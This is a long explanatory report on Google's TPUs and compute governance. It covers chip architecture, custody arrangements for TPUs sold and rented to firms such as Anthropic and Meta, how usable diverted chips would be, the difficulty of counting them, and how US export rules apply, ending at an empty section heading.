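# What Google's TPUs Change for the Governance of AI Computing Power

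## Governing AI through its chips, and what a TPU is

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence by monitoring, allocating or restricting access to advanced computing hardware, or "compute". This hardware consists of accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. For years, the accelerators that mattered to governments were the graphics processing units (GPUs) of one American company, Nvidia. Google meanwhile designed its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). It first used TPUs for its own services, then rented them to others, and has recently begun selling them for use in customers' own data centers. Developers now train leading AI models on them. How a second supplier affects compute governance depends on why controlling chips is a way to influence AI.

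### Why chips are a handle on AI

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the argument for governing AI through its chips at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and they credit T. Hwang (2018) as among the first to make it. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, and skilled people to put them together. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them a better point of control.

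One is detectability. Training an advanced model takes thousands of accelerators, which are usually in one place and draw a great deal of power. A Microsoft data center in Iowa, of the type used to train GPT-4, probably had a capacity above 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of that size existed in 2023.

Chips are also excludable. To use an accelerator, someone must have one or, more commonly, rent one from a cloud company, and whoever physically has the chip can cut the user off, most crudely by disconnecting the network or the power. Two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time, whereas any number of people can read the same published algorithm. Quantifiability is the simplest of the four properties, because an inspector can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory and bandwidth.

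The last property is concentration. Few firms can make advanced chips, and newcomers need many years and billions of dollars to join them.

These properties can give a government visibility into who is able to build powerful AI, influence over which projects get computing power, and a way to enforce rules by withholding chips from those who break them. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge limits. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so small deployments escape these controls. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and some dangerous narrow models need little to begin with. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

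### How concentration came to mean Nvidia

Several links of the AI chip supply chain are concentrated in a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020, TSMC held about 90% of the market for contract manufacturing at the 10-nanometer process and below, and Samsung held the rest. Nvidia, which designs chips, is downstream of both ASML and TSMC.

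The United States also controls chipmaking equipment, which affects earlier links in the supply chain. But ASML sells to chip factories and TSMC makes chips to order for design firms, so the designer that sells the finished chip is much better placed to know which company is filling a data center. For most of the accelerators a buyer could obtain, that designer was Nvidia, because Google kept its TPUs in its own data centers. In practice, rules on accelerator sales therefore applied mostly to GPUs, even though US export law defines the controlled chips by performance, not brand.

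Published estimates of Nvidia's market share range from about 80% to over 90%. The upper figure, which Sastry and colleagues give from 2021 and 2023 sources, is Nvidia's share of data-center GPU design. It excludes TPUs, which are not GPUs, so an estimate that covers all AI accelerators must be lower. This probably explains at least part of the range. Shares based on revenue also tend to understate how much of the world's AI computing runs on Google's chips, because the TPUs Google makes for its own use have no sale price.

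### What a TPU is

GPUs began as chips for drawing computer graphics, a task that breaks down into many small calculations that can run at the same time. Neural networks break down the same way, and their rapid progress dates from about 2010 to 2012, when researchers first used GPUs to train them.

A TPU is an application-specific integrated circuit, a chip built for one kind of job. That job is multiplying matrices, or large grids of numbers, which makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. At the center of the chip is a type of matrix unit called a systolic array. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the chip reads data from memory once and passes it through thousands of arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the number it receives, adds the product to a running total and passes the result to its neighbor. The chip therefore doesn't have to return to memory at every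 step, which would take more time and energy than the arithmetic itself. Nvidia's data-center GPUs now have matrix units too, so the difference is smaller than it was, though a GPU still handles a wider range of work.

Individual TPUs are not the fastest chips. Nvidia's Rubin R200 is rated at 50 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) on 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*, while the TPU 8t, Google's newest training chip, peaks at 12.6. Google compensates by connecting large numbers of chips so that they work as one machine.

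Google calls a cluster of TPUs on a dedicated high-speed network a pod, and customers can rent part of one, called a slice. The training chips are connected in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which the ends of each row, column and stack are joined to form a ring. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) calculate in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that in a block of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip travels halfway round each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. That is tolerable in ordinary training, where chips exchange data mostly with their neighbors, but slow for models in which any chip may need to reach any other. The TPU 8i, the version for running finished models, therefore uses a different network called Boardfly, which has direct optical links between fully connected groups of chips and cuts the longest route among 1,024 chips to seven steps. Beyond the pod, another network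 can link more than 134,000 of the 8t training chips, and Google states that its software can spread a single training job over more than a million chips.

### From an in-house chip to the eighth generation

In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026), Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes that Google designed the first TPU more than a decade ago for its own needs, including voice recognition and translation. Broadcom, an American chip company, helped with the design and coordinated production. The second generation, TPU v2, was the first that outsiders could rent, according to insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025). Google launched Ironwood, the seventh generation, in 2025.

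In April 2026 Google split its eighth TPU generation into two chips. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* presented the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, which means running finished models. In November Google added two variants: the 8tx, for confidential work by governments and regulated firms, and the 8i Max, which puts two 8i chips in one package. In mid-November 2026 Google still listed all four as "coming soon", so the newest TPUs ordinary cloud customers could rent were Ironwood and the sixth generation, Trillium.

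The figures below are Google's, except those for the older v5p, which come from The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*. The v5p's speed per chip and the 8i's speed per pod are calculated from the other columns. An exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

| System | Chips in the largest pod | Peak per chip (petaflops) | Peak per pod (exaflops) | Size of number |
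|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 8,960 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 8-bit |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 4.6 | 42.5 | 8-bit |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | 12.6 | 121 | 4-bit |
| TPU 8i | 1,024 active | 10.1 | 10.3 | 4-bit |

The last column matters because a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones. Gupta and Mugazambi state that the 8t's 4-bit mode doubles the throughput of its matrix unit. Google claims "nearly 3x" the compute per pod by comparing the 8t's 4-bit figure with Ironwood's 8-bit one. If the 8t runs at half speed on 8-bit numbers, as the doubling implies, an 8t pod reaches about 60 exaflops, roughly 1.4 times Ironwood's figure.

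Earlier comparisons have the same weakness. At the Hot Chips conference, Google (2025) credited Ironwood with more than ten times the compute of TPU v5p. That ratio matches The Next Platform's numbers only if the v5p's speed is measured in 16-bit arithmetic; at 8 bits, the gain is about fivefold. Google's *Ironwood* also claims more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's top-ranked supercomputer, but that ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic. Chip performance can therefore be measured, provided everyone states the bit length of the numbers. US export rules deal with this by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation.

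### The software

A chip needs software that turns a developer's code into instructions for it. Developers usually write models in a framework, a library of ready-made operations. Google's is JAX. Most AI developers use PyTorch, which came from Meta, so Google's *TorchTPU* calls native PyTorch support on TPUs crucial. A compiler named XLA then translates the model into instructions for the TPU. Nvidia's counterpart is CUDA, and the large amount of code people have written for it over the years is one of the main things that keep developers on GPUs.

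PyTorch users could already run code on TPUs through a conversion layer, PyTorch/XLA. PyTorch announced in May 2026 that TorchTPU, Google's new way to run PyTorch code on TPUs with few changes, would replace that layer once it became public. TorchTPU was in private beta in early September, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, and by mid-November Google Cloud described it as open source.

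### Three tests of a mature second stack

An accelerator stack is the chip together with the networking, compiler and software that large AI jobs need. A second stack matters to governance only if developers can in practice use it instead of Nvidia's. Three tests of this are whether anyone has trained frontier models (the most capable of their day) on it, whether it has large customers outside the company that designed it, and whether outsiders support it in their software.

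TPUs easily pass the training test. Google has trained and served its Gemini models on them for years. But Google can design its chips and models to fit each other, so Gemini alone would be weak evidence that TPUs suit other developers. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) that Anthropic has committed to more than one million TPUs, mainly for training.

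They also pass the customer test, though more recently. Vahdat counts nearly 100 customers, among them AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) names Apple, Meta, Oracle, Anthropic and Jump Trading. It also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that TPU sales, excluding what customers pay to use TPUs through Google's cloud, will grow from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion by 2028. The 2028 figure is an uncertain forecast. According to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026), Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in September that its TPU sales were twice those of the nearest rival among the giant cloud companies. That comparison leaves out Nvidia, which still dominates the market. The number of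 customers also doesn't show how much each one uses, since a university that rents a slice and a laboratory that takes a million chips each count as one.

Results are mixed for software developed outside Google. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source engines that serve a finished model to many users at once, both run on TPUs, but Google has done much of the work itself. A Google team wrote the post in which vLLM introduced its unified TPU backend. RadixArk, a company that maintains SGLang, agreed to work with Google on full TPU support, according to LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that in October Meta was serving AI in production on TPUs through a PyTorch version of SGLang. That is a real advance, since Meta created PyTorch and had no special reason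 to favor Google's tools.

The maintainers of vLLM and SGLang still put most of their launch-day effort for new open models into Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis published the first independent inference measurements of Google's Ironwood TPU only in September 2026, and found up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. However, Google engineers helped tune the system, and the test used only one model, which Google had chosen to develop the software on first. A laboratory with its own performance engineers can therefore treat TPUs as a full alternative today, but a small company that wants to download a model and run it the same day is still better off with a GPU.

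### Five claims about TPUs

The case that this second stack makes AI easier to govern rests on five claims:

1. TPUs stay in known hands: Google, or one of a small number of large firms that Google can name, has custody of almost every TPU.
2. TPUs are absent from China: no significant number of them has reached the country, whether by sale or by smuggling.
3. TPU users are easier to check: most of them rent from Google, so one supplier can establish who they are and what they run, whereas users of Nvidia's chips are scattered over many owners and clouds.
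4. TPUs give governments a second point of leverage: conditions placed on Google can reach developers whom conditions placed on Nvidia would miss.
5. TPUs reduce dependence on one vendor's cooperation: a measure that needs a chip designer's help, such as a built-in check of a chip's location, no longer hangs on Nvidia's willingness alone.

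## Who holds the chips

The claim that TPUs stay in known hands is about custody, meaning who physically holds and runs a chip. Press reports on TPU deals often confuse custody with ownership and use, although a different company can fill each role. The owner has legal title and can sell the chip. The host supplies the building, power and cooling, and controls who may enter. The operator keeps the machines working and decides whose programs run on them. The host and operator together have custody. The user sends work over a network and may never go near the hardware.

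Different rules involve different parties. Export controls apply mainly when a chip is shipped. Inspectors who want to count chips need the host to let them in, and an order to stop a training run has to reach the operator, who can carry it out in minutes. When Google rents out a TPU in its own data center, it is the owner, host and operator, and only the user is a separate party. According to Business Standard's *Hardware for AI*, Google handled all its TPUs this way until the recent deals.

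### The chips Google keeps

Google still keeps most TPUs in its data centers, either to run its own services or to rent out through Google Cloud, as Ghoshal (2026) reported in July in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that Google's first priority was the computing it needed to compete at the frontier of AI. Google therefore holds on to TPUs because it is short of them, a business decision it could change once it has chips to spare.

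Google Cloud also rents out TPUs from data centers in several countries outside the United States, including the Netherlands and Japan. Google can cut off customers using those chips as easily as it can in the United States, but the local government can also send inspectors or issue its own orders.

### Anthropic's million chips

Anthropic's order includes the largest known move of TPUs out of Google's custody. According to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) in *TPUv7*, Anthropic buys 400,000 Ironwood chips directly from Broadcom, in finished racks worth about $10 billion, and rents another 600,000 through Google Cloud, in a deal they estimate at $42 billion.

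Google has more control over the rented chips than over the purchased ones. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays $1.60 per hour for each rented chip. At that price, 600,000 chips cost $960,000 an hour, so $42 billion pays for about 43,750 hours, or five years. During that time, Google operates the chips and can stop the service, subject to its contract. For the purchased chips, the seller's main chance to refuse comes before delivery.

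Patel and colleagues write that Anthropic will deploy the purchased chips in its own facilities, but other companies do most of the physical work. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, both from the cryptocurrency mining industry, supply the data centers. Fluidstack, a neocloud (a young company that mainly rents out AI accelerators), installs the racks, tests them and handles repairs on site. Anthropic therefore owns and uses the chips, but companies little known outside the industry have custody of them.

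One of the sites is Lake Mariner, in western New York, which TeraWulf is developing with Fluidstack. TechSpot, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that the developers plan to rent computing power from thousands of Google's chips to Anthropic, which would make Anthropic only a user there. ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026) instead described Anthropic as buying chips from Broadcom and placing them in Fluidstack's data centers. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic buys some chips and rents others, and in either case Google doesn't run the site.

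The split between rented and purchased chips is also uncertain. ServerNews cited a later X post in which SemiAnalysis said Anthropic would acquire about one million Ironwoods to run at sites it controls. If that replaced the earlier plan, most of the order would leave Google's custody, but if it only loosely summarized that plan, 60% would stay.

### Why cryptocurrency miners host TPUs

According to Patel and colleagues, Google's main bottleneck is electricity, and Google can take up to three years to sign a contract with a new data-center landlord. Neoclouds can sign quickly with cryptocurrency miners, who already have power connections, but struggle to finance the buildings because a data-center lease typically runs 15 years or more, while a cluster of chips earns money for only four or five.

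Google covers that gap with a credit backstop, a promise to step in if Fluidstack cannot pay its rent. TechSpot puts the guarantee for Lake Mariner at $3.2 billion. Google is also providing $1.4 billion in guarantees for a computing lease in Colorado City, Texas, and backing River Bend, a $7 billion development related to Anthropic near Baton Rouge, Louisiana. All three sites are in the United States, so American officials can inspect them without another government's consent.

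The guarantee is a promise to pay, which gives Google influence over whether a site gets built but not control of the machines. It could even make Google less willing to cut a site off, because Google would owe the rent if the chips stopped earning money and Fluidstack fell behind. Google's stake in Anthropic gives it little control either, since Patel and colleagues report that the stake carries no voting rights and is capped at 15%.

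Nvidia also affected who hosts TPUs. It has invested in many of the best-known neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, and Patel and colleagues argue that these firms have a strong incentive to avoid rival chips. That left TPU hosting to Fluidstack and the former miners. Chen (2026), in *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*, reported that Google was now courting neoclouds built around Nvidia. If it succeeds, TPUs will go to companies that already hold GPUs, and regulators will see less difference between the two kinds of chip.

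### Crux AI and Oracle

Google is also helping to create new TPU clouds. Crux AI, its venture with the investment firm Blackstone, has $5 billion from Blackstone and plans to bring 500 megawatts of capacity online in 2027, according to ServerNews. It aims to reach 2 gigawatts in the longer term. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, a former Google executive, runs the company.

Patel and colleagues say Anthropic's million chips need more than a gigawatt, or more than a kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that ratio, 500 megawatts would support somewhat fewer than 500,000 Ironwoods. This estimate is rough because newer TPUs draw different amounts of power, but it suggests that Crux could soon hold about as many chips as Anthropic is buying.

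Custody at Crux may vary by site. ServerNews lists site formats including empty buildings with power already connected, buildings designed for one customer, modules in shared data centers, and sites Crux will build for itself. In a shared data center, another company controls physical access. In September, Crux was still advertising for a head of data-center operations.

Oracle, a more established host, announced in October 2026 that its cloud would offer TPUs from 2027 and that it would provide the power, cooling and data-center networking. It will be the first giant cloud company other than Google to offer them. Customers will deal with Oracle, so Google will be one step further from the people who use the chips. Oracle and Google did not announce who will own the chips.

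### Chips in customers' own buildings

Google has also begun delivering TPUs to customers' own data centers. Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors in July that the first deliveries took place in the second quarter of 2026. According to Ghoshal, she didn't name the customers or describe the commercial terms. The revenue was small, and Alphabet expected more in 2027. Pichai had said in April that Google would consider selling to AI laboratories, capital-markets firms and users of high-performance computing.

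In October, Google Cloud's Kurian presented this as a general offer. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) quotes him as saying that Google was making TPU systems available to customers who want them in their own data centers, and widening availability through other providers. Kurian said Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers and that they start on Google Cloud. Buyers who began as cloud customers already have an account and payment history with Google, which is some reassurance about who the first buyers are.

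The press has been least clear about where the TPUs that Meta uses are. In October, a Tom's Hardware headline placed them in Meta's data centers, but the article reported only that the chips were serving AI "in production at Meta". Software engineers use "in production" for any system that handles real users, wherever the machine is. Meta's own statement doesn't give a location either. *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Meta says it runs language models, advertising and recommendation systems on TPUs in key production uses.

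Meta's production work probably runs on rented TPUs in Google's buildings, and chips may move into Meta's own buildings from 2027. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*, citing The Information, described a multi-year rental contract in early 2026 and reported that Meta was looking into buying TPUs for its own data centers from the following year. Business Standard had earlier reported the same sequence, with rental in 2026 and possible use in Meta's buildings in 2027. This isn't certain, because Alphabet's unnamed customers of early 2026 could include Meta.

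If Meta bought TPUs outright, it would own, host, operate and use them. Because it has long experience of building and running data centers, it could run them for years with little help from Google.

### What Google can still do after delivery

| Arrangement | Owner | Host and operator | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centers | Google | Google | Google and its cloud customers |
| Anthropic's purchased racks | Anthropic, by most accounts | TeraWulf or Cipher Mining as host, Fluidstack as operator | Anthropic |
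| Crux AI | Not announced | Crux AI, with partners at some sites | Crux AI's customers |
| Oracle's cloud | Not announced | Oracle | Oracle's cloud customers |
| Customers' own data centers | The customer | The customer or its contractor | The customer |

In its own data centers, Google can see which account has reserved which chips, cancel the reservation and, if necessary, cut the power. It is harder to say what Google can learn about the work running on them. At Crux and Oracle, Google would need the operator to suspend an account. It can still put pressure on an unwilling operator by withholding later deliveries, which both companies need for expansions planned over several years.

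Google has the least control over chips that it or Broadcom has sold outright. It can refuse to ship more and, to the extent that its contracts allow, stop providing repairs, spare parts and software updates. When Kurian described what a TPU system includes, he listed hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking, but didn't mention any means of switching the system off remotely.

Withholding spare parts would work slowly, but it would affect large training runs first. Patel and colleagues explain that Google gets diminishing returns from very large groups of TPUs, because a bigger group is more likely to contain a failed component. A fleet without spares would therefore lose its largest working groups while many smaller ones kept running. The owner could keep serving finished models long after large-scale training became difficult.

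The claim that TPUs stay in known hands is therefore accurate today if it means that Google knows who has them. Google keeps most of the chips, and it or Broadcom knows where the first large shipments went. The claim is weaker if it means that a government or the public knows, because Alphabet hasn't named its first on-site customers. It will weaken further in 2027, when Oracle and Crux plan to start renting out TPUs and Alphabet expects to book more sales. Renting also lets many customers use chips that only a few companies have bought.

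### Whether a stolen TPU is useless

Defenders of the claim also argue that a TPU is nearly worthless away from its proper site, because it needs its pod, its network and Google's software. A GPU can go into a fairly standard server, and a buyer can find the software and people to run it almost anywhere. If that is right, weak custody matters less for TPUs than for GPUs.

The hardware gives the argument some support. Patel and colleagues describe an Ironwood rack as 16 trays with four chips each, or 64 chips. A cable connects each tray to a separate tray of ordinary processors. Liquid-cooled racks also need cold plates and coolant. At the reported price of about $25,000 per chip, a rack costs about $1.6 million, and Anthropic's 400,000 chips would fill 6,250 racks. A thief could not carry off a rack unnoticed and would find few buyers for a single loose chip.

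The network is less of an obstacle than it first appears. The 64 chips in a rack form a cube, four along each edge, and each chip has links to six neighbors. Chips on the surface of the cube have some of their links on optical fibers, which run through switches to the opposite face. Each of the 6 faces has 16 chips, so 96 of the rack's 384 link ends are optical. The other 288, or three-quarters, use copper cables or the circuit board.

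A stolen rack without the optical switches would therefore keep most of its connections. The cube would lose its wraparound links, so a message between opposite corners would take 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 steps, compared with at most 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 in the complete network. That is slower but still workable for many jobs. Google offers slices as small as four chips, so TPUs can do useful work without a full pod of 9,216. ServerNews mentions a rumor that the racks for Anthropic will have a simpler network, which would make each rack easier to use on its own.

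A thief with a handful of racks couldn't train a frontier model, but a few stolen chips could run a finished one. The TPU 8i, Google's inference chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, and its basic building block has four chips. Their combined 1,152 gigabytes is just enough for a trillion-parameter model stored as 8-bit numbers, which takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Copper cables join these blocks into groups of 32 chips with more than 9,000 gigabytes in total, so a small stolen group could run very large models without any optical switches.

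Google's software was once the better protection because outsiders had few ways to run their own models well on TPUs, but open-source tools have removed much of that difficulty. In October 2025 the SGLang project released a free engine for running models on TPUs (LMSYS, *SGLang-Jax*, 2025). By July 2026 the engine's listed models included Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, all from Chinese developers (LMSYS, 2026). AntTech's *Unlock Native TPU Inference with SGLang-Jax* states that a team at the Chinese company Ant Group helped develop the engine. If so, engineers in China, which the US government wants to keep from getting advanced chips, already know how to run models on TPUs.

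TorchTPU, now open source, made TPUs still easier to use. Help Net Security reports that a user of Hugging Face's model library can send a model to a TPU by changing one argument. Google's work to attract legitimate customers also helps anyone who obtains a TPU by other means.

Google has kept control of some of the lower layers. Patel and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Google had not open-sourced its TPU compiler, the runtime that manages the chips, or the code for training across several pods. They said this frustrated users, who couldn't work out why their programs failed. TorchTPU still relies on the compiler because it passes programs to XLA, according to SemiAnalysis's glossary. Similarly, SGLang requires a Google Cloud machine or a "compatible TPU runtime".

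However, closed software can still be copied and run, although it is hard to repair or modify without the source code. Google could use software to stop a stolen TPU from working only if the program needed new permission from Google before starting, which would require checks built into the chip and its software. Without such checks, a thief would mainly lose updates, support and the ability to fix serious faults.

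Besides the theft of single chips or racks, an owner could ship an entire installed system to a forbidden customer, or a neocloud could sell its equipment after going bankrupt. The new holder would then have the racks, network and software that Kurian describes as part of the product. The argument that diverted TPUs are useless therefore holds for a loose chip, and to some extent for a few racks used to train a frontier model. It is weak for small groups of chips running finished models, and has almost no force for a complete system.

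### How many TPUs there are

To judge whether Google and a few known firms hold almost every TPU, a regulator would need to know how many exist. Nvidia sells its GPUs to other companies, so an analyst can roughly estimate their number by dividing Nvidia's published revenue by typical prices. Large buyers also often announce their orders.

A chip that a company makes for itself leaves much less evidence. Google buys TPUs through its design partners, mainly Broadcom, and puts them in its own buildings. Broadcom reports the revenue together with revenue from its other business. Alphabet includes the cost in its capital spending, along with buildings, power equipment and the Nvidia GPUs that Google buys for its cloud. Neither company has to publish the number of TPUs. Google's revenue from search, advertising, Gemini and cloud services doesn't show how many chips were used to produce it.

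Outside estimates therefore work backward from contracts, money or power, and each method has a large margin of error. Contracts give only a partial count. Anthropic's order covers about a million chips, but it includes chips Google had yet to deliver and leaves out the chips Google uses itself.

Estimating chip counts from spending gives a wider view, but the result depends on the assumed price. If $10 billion buys 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks, each chip costs $25,000. An analyst who assumed $15,000 per chip, because Google buys some parts of the rack separately, would estimate about 667,000 chips from the same spending. The mix of older and newer generations would also change the estimate. The method became harder with the eighth generation because, according to Tom's Hardware, MediaTek joined Broadcom as a design partner. Analysts must now separate TPU revenue from other revenue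 in two companies' accounts.

Estimates based on power start from the electrical capacity of known data centers, which satellite images and planning documents can help establish. But Google's data centers contain GPUs and ordinary servers as well as TPUs, and outsiders don't know the proportions.

Google's TPU sales to other companies will improve the financial record of its chips but loosen its custody of them. Kurian told investors in October that sales of TPU systems had been "a meaningful contributor" to revenue growth at Google Cloud, which took in $30.7 billion in the quarter. As those sales grow, Alphabet will have more reason to report them separately. But the record will cover only the chips that leave Google. A government that wants a reliable count of the larger number that stay will have to ask Google.

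## Why TPUs are not sold to China

TPUs may be absent from China both because US export law restricts them and because Google did not sell them to anyone for years. Governments can't assume that either will remain true, because the law and Google's plans could both change.

### How US law measures a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what goods and technology need an export license. Entry 3A090 on its control list covers advanced AI chips based on their performance, regardless of who designed them. BIS (2023) listed both tensor processing units and GPUs as examples in the October 2023 rule that set the entry's thresholds.

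The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate is the multiply-and-add step that a TPU's matrix unit repeats. Data sheets count it as two operations, which is why the formula contains a 2. TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet times the number of bits.

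A chip falls under the upper tier, 3A090.a, if it meets either of two conditions:

- its TPP is 4,800 or more, or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the parts of the chip that use advanced transistors. This condition covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of about 6.7, so it needs a license even though its TPP is under 4,800. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data-center chips.

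Ironwood has more than seven times the TPP that triggers the control, so the density test is not needed. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 4,614 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,614 × 8 = 36,912. At 16 bits, the peak is half as high, at 2,307 trillion, so the TPP is the same.

When a chip's TPP varies with the bit length, the highest value counts. BIS also uses the fastest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so Google's published figures are enough to show that Ironwood needs a license.

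TPUs are controlled because of the performance thresholds. The control list also has a separate entry for "systolic array computers", a name that seems to describe TPUs. But the entry covers only machines whose users can control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates, and TPU customers don't program their chips that way.

TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, so a shipment from there to China might never pass through the United States. US law still covers many such shipments through the foreign direct product rule, which applies to foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology. A broad new chip rule that BIS issued in November 2026 keeps this provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

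The October 2023 rule also set a presumption of denial for license applications involving China, the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5) and Macau. BIS officials would refuse an application unless the applicant persuaded them to approve it.

### The January 2026 exception

BIS relaxed that policy for some chips in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, and it often limits how fast the chip can run a finished model. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips under both limits. It expected the change to bring about 100 more license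 applications a year.

Officials can still refuse an application under case-by-case review, and applicants must meet several conditions to qualify for that review. They must show that the United States has enough supply. Exports to China must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

There is also a limit on volume. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If a company has shipped 1,000 units of a chip to American customers for domestic use, it can send at most 500 to China and Macau combined.

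An independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before export. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the buyer or the seller. It checks that the chip's processing performance, memory and connections to other chips are no better than stated in the application.

The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and how it checks its own customers, confirm that the chips are not for military use, and list intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not pass model weights trained on the chips to users the application didn't disclose, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so this condition controls models trained on the chips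 as well as the chips themselves.

Only exports from the United States qualify. BIS still applies the presumption of denial to chips shipped to China directly from another country, so TPUs made in Taiwan would have to pass through the United States first.

### Whether an older TPU would qualify

Google Cloud publishes the figures needed to compare three TPU generations with the January ceilings. The TPP values below use the faster of each chip's 8-bit and 16-bit results.

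| Chip | Peak speed used (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Under both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 459 at 16 bits | 7,344 | 2,765 | Yes |
| Trillium | 918 at 16 bits | 14,688 | 1,638 | Yes |
| Ironwood | 4,614 at 8 bits | 36,912 | 7,380 | No |
| January 2026 ceiling | | 21,000 | 6,500 | |

Google Cloud lists the same speed for the v5p with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The Next Platform's figures imply a higher 8-bit speed of about 0.9 petaflops, which gives almost the same TPP.

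Trillium is under both ceilings, reaching about 70% of the TPP ceiling and a quarter of the bandwidth ceiling. Ironwood exceeds both. The eighth generation exceeds at least the TPP ceiling, because Google's 4-bit figures give a TPP of about 50,000 for the TPU 8t and about 40,000 for the 8i.

The ceilings apply to single chips, and Google's system is powerful because it connects many of them. Applicants must report the bandwidth between chips, but BIS set no ceiling on it. The v5p has the same bandwidth between chips as Ironwood, 1,200 gigabytes per second, and a full v5p pod has 8,960 chips. Their combined TPP is about 66 million, nominally equal to that of nearly 1,800 Ironwoods. A v5p pod could therefore be a powerful training system even though each chip is well under the ceilings.

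For an older TPU, the volume cap is a bigger obstacle than performance. BIS caps shipments to China at half the number of units shipped to commercial customers in the United States. Google has mostly kept its TPUs and rented out time on them, which isn't shipping them to customers in the ordinary sense. If Google had shipped no Trilliums to American customers, it could ship none to China. BIS could decide to count rented chips, but the wording of the rule doesn't suggest it.

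The rule also covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. Google Cloud customers could rent Trillium then, but BIS would have to decide whether renting counts as commercial availability.

Google would also struggle to meet the supply condition. An exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, and Google is short of TPUs. Testing would be difficult too, because an independent laboratory would need a working TPU system and Google's software to check a chip.

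A weaker chip made for China wouldn't solve these problems. Ironwood consists of two smaller chips, or chiplets, in one package. If performance divides evenly between them, one chiplet has a TPP of 18,456 and a memory bandwidth of 3,690 gigabytes per second, so half an Ironwood would fit under both ceilings. But it would be a new product, so the volume cap would again allow none for China until Google had sold some in the United States. Google would also have to persuade BIS to overlook the requirement that the chip was already on the market in January 2026.

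Trillium therefore passes the technical test but probably can't meet the other conditions today. That could change if Google started selling older TPUs to American customers in large numbers.

### Headquarters count, not location

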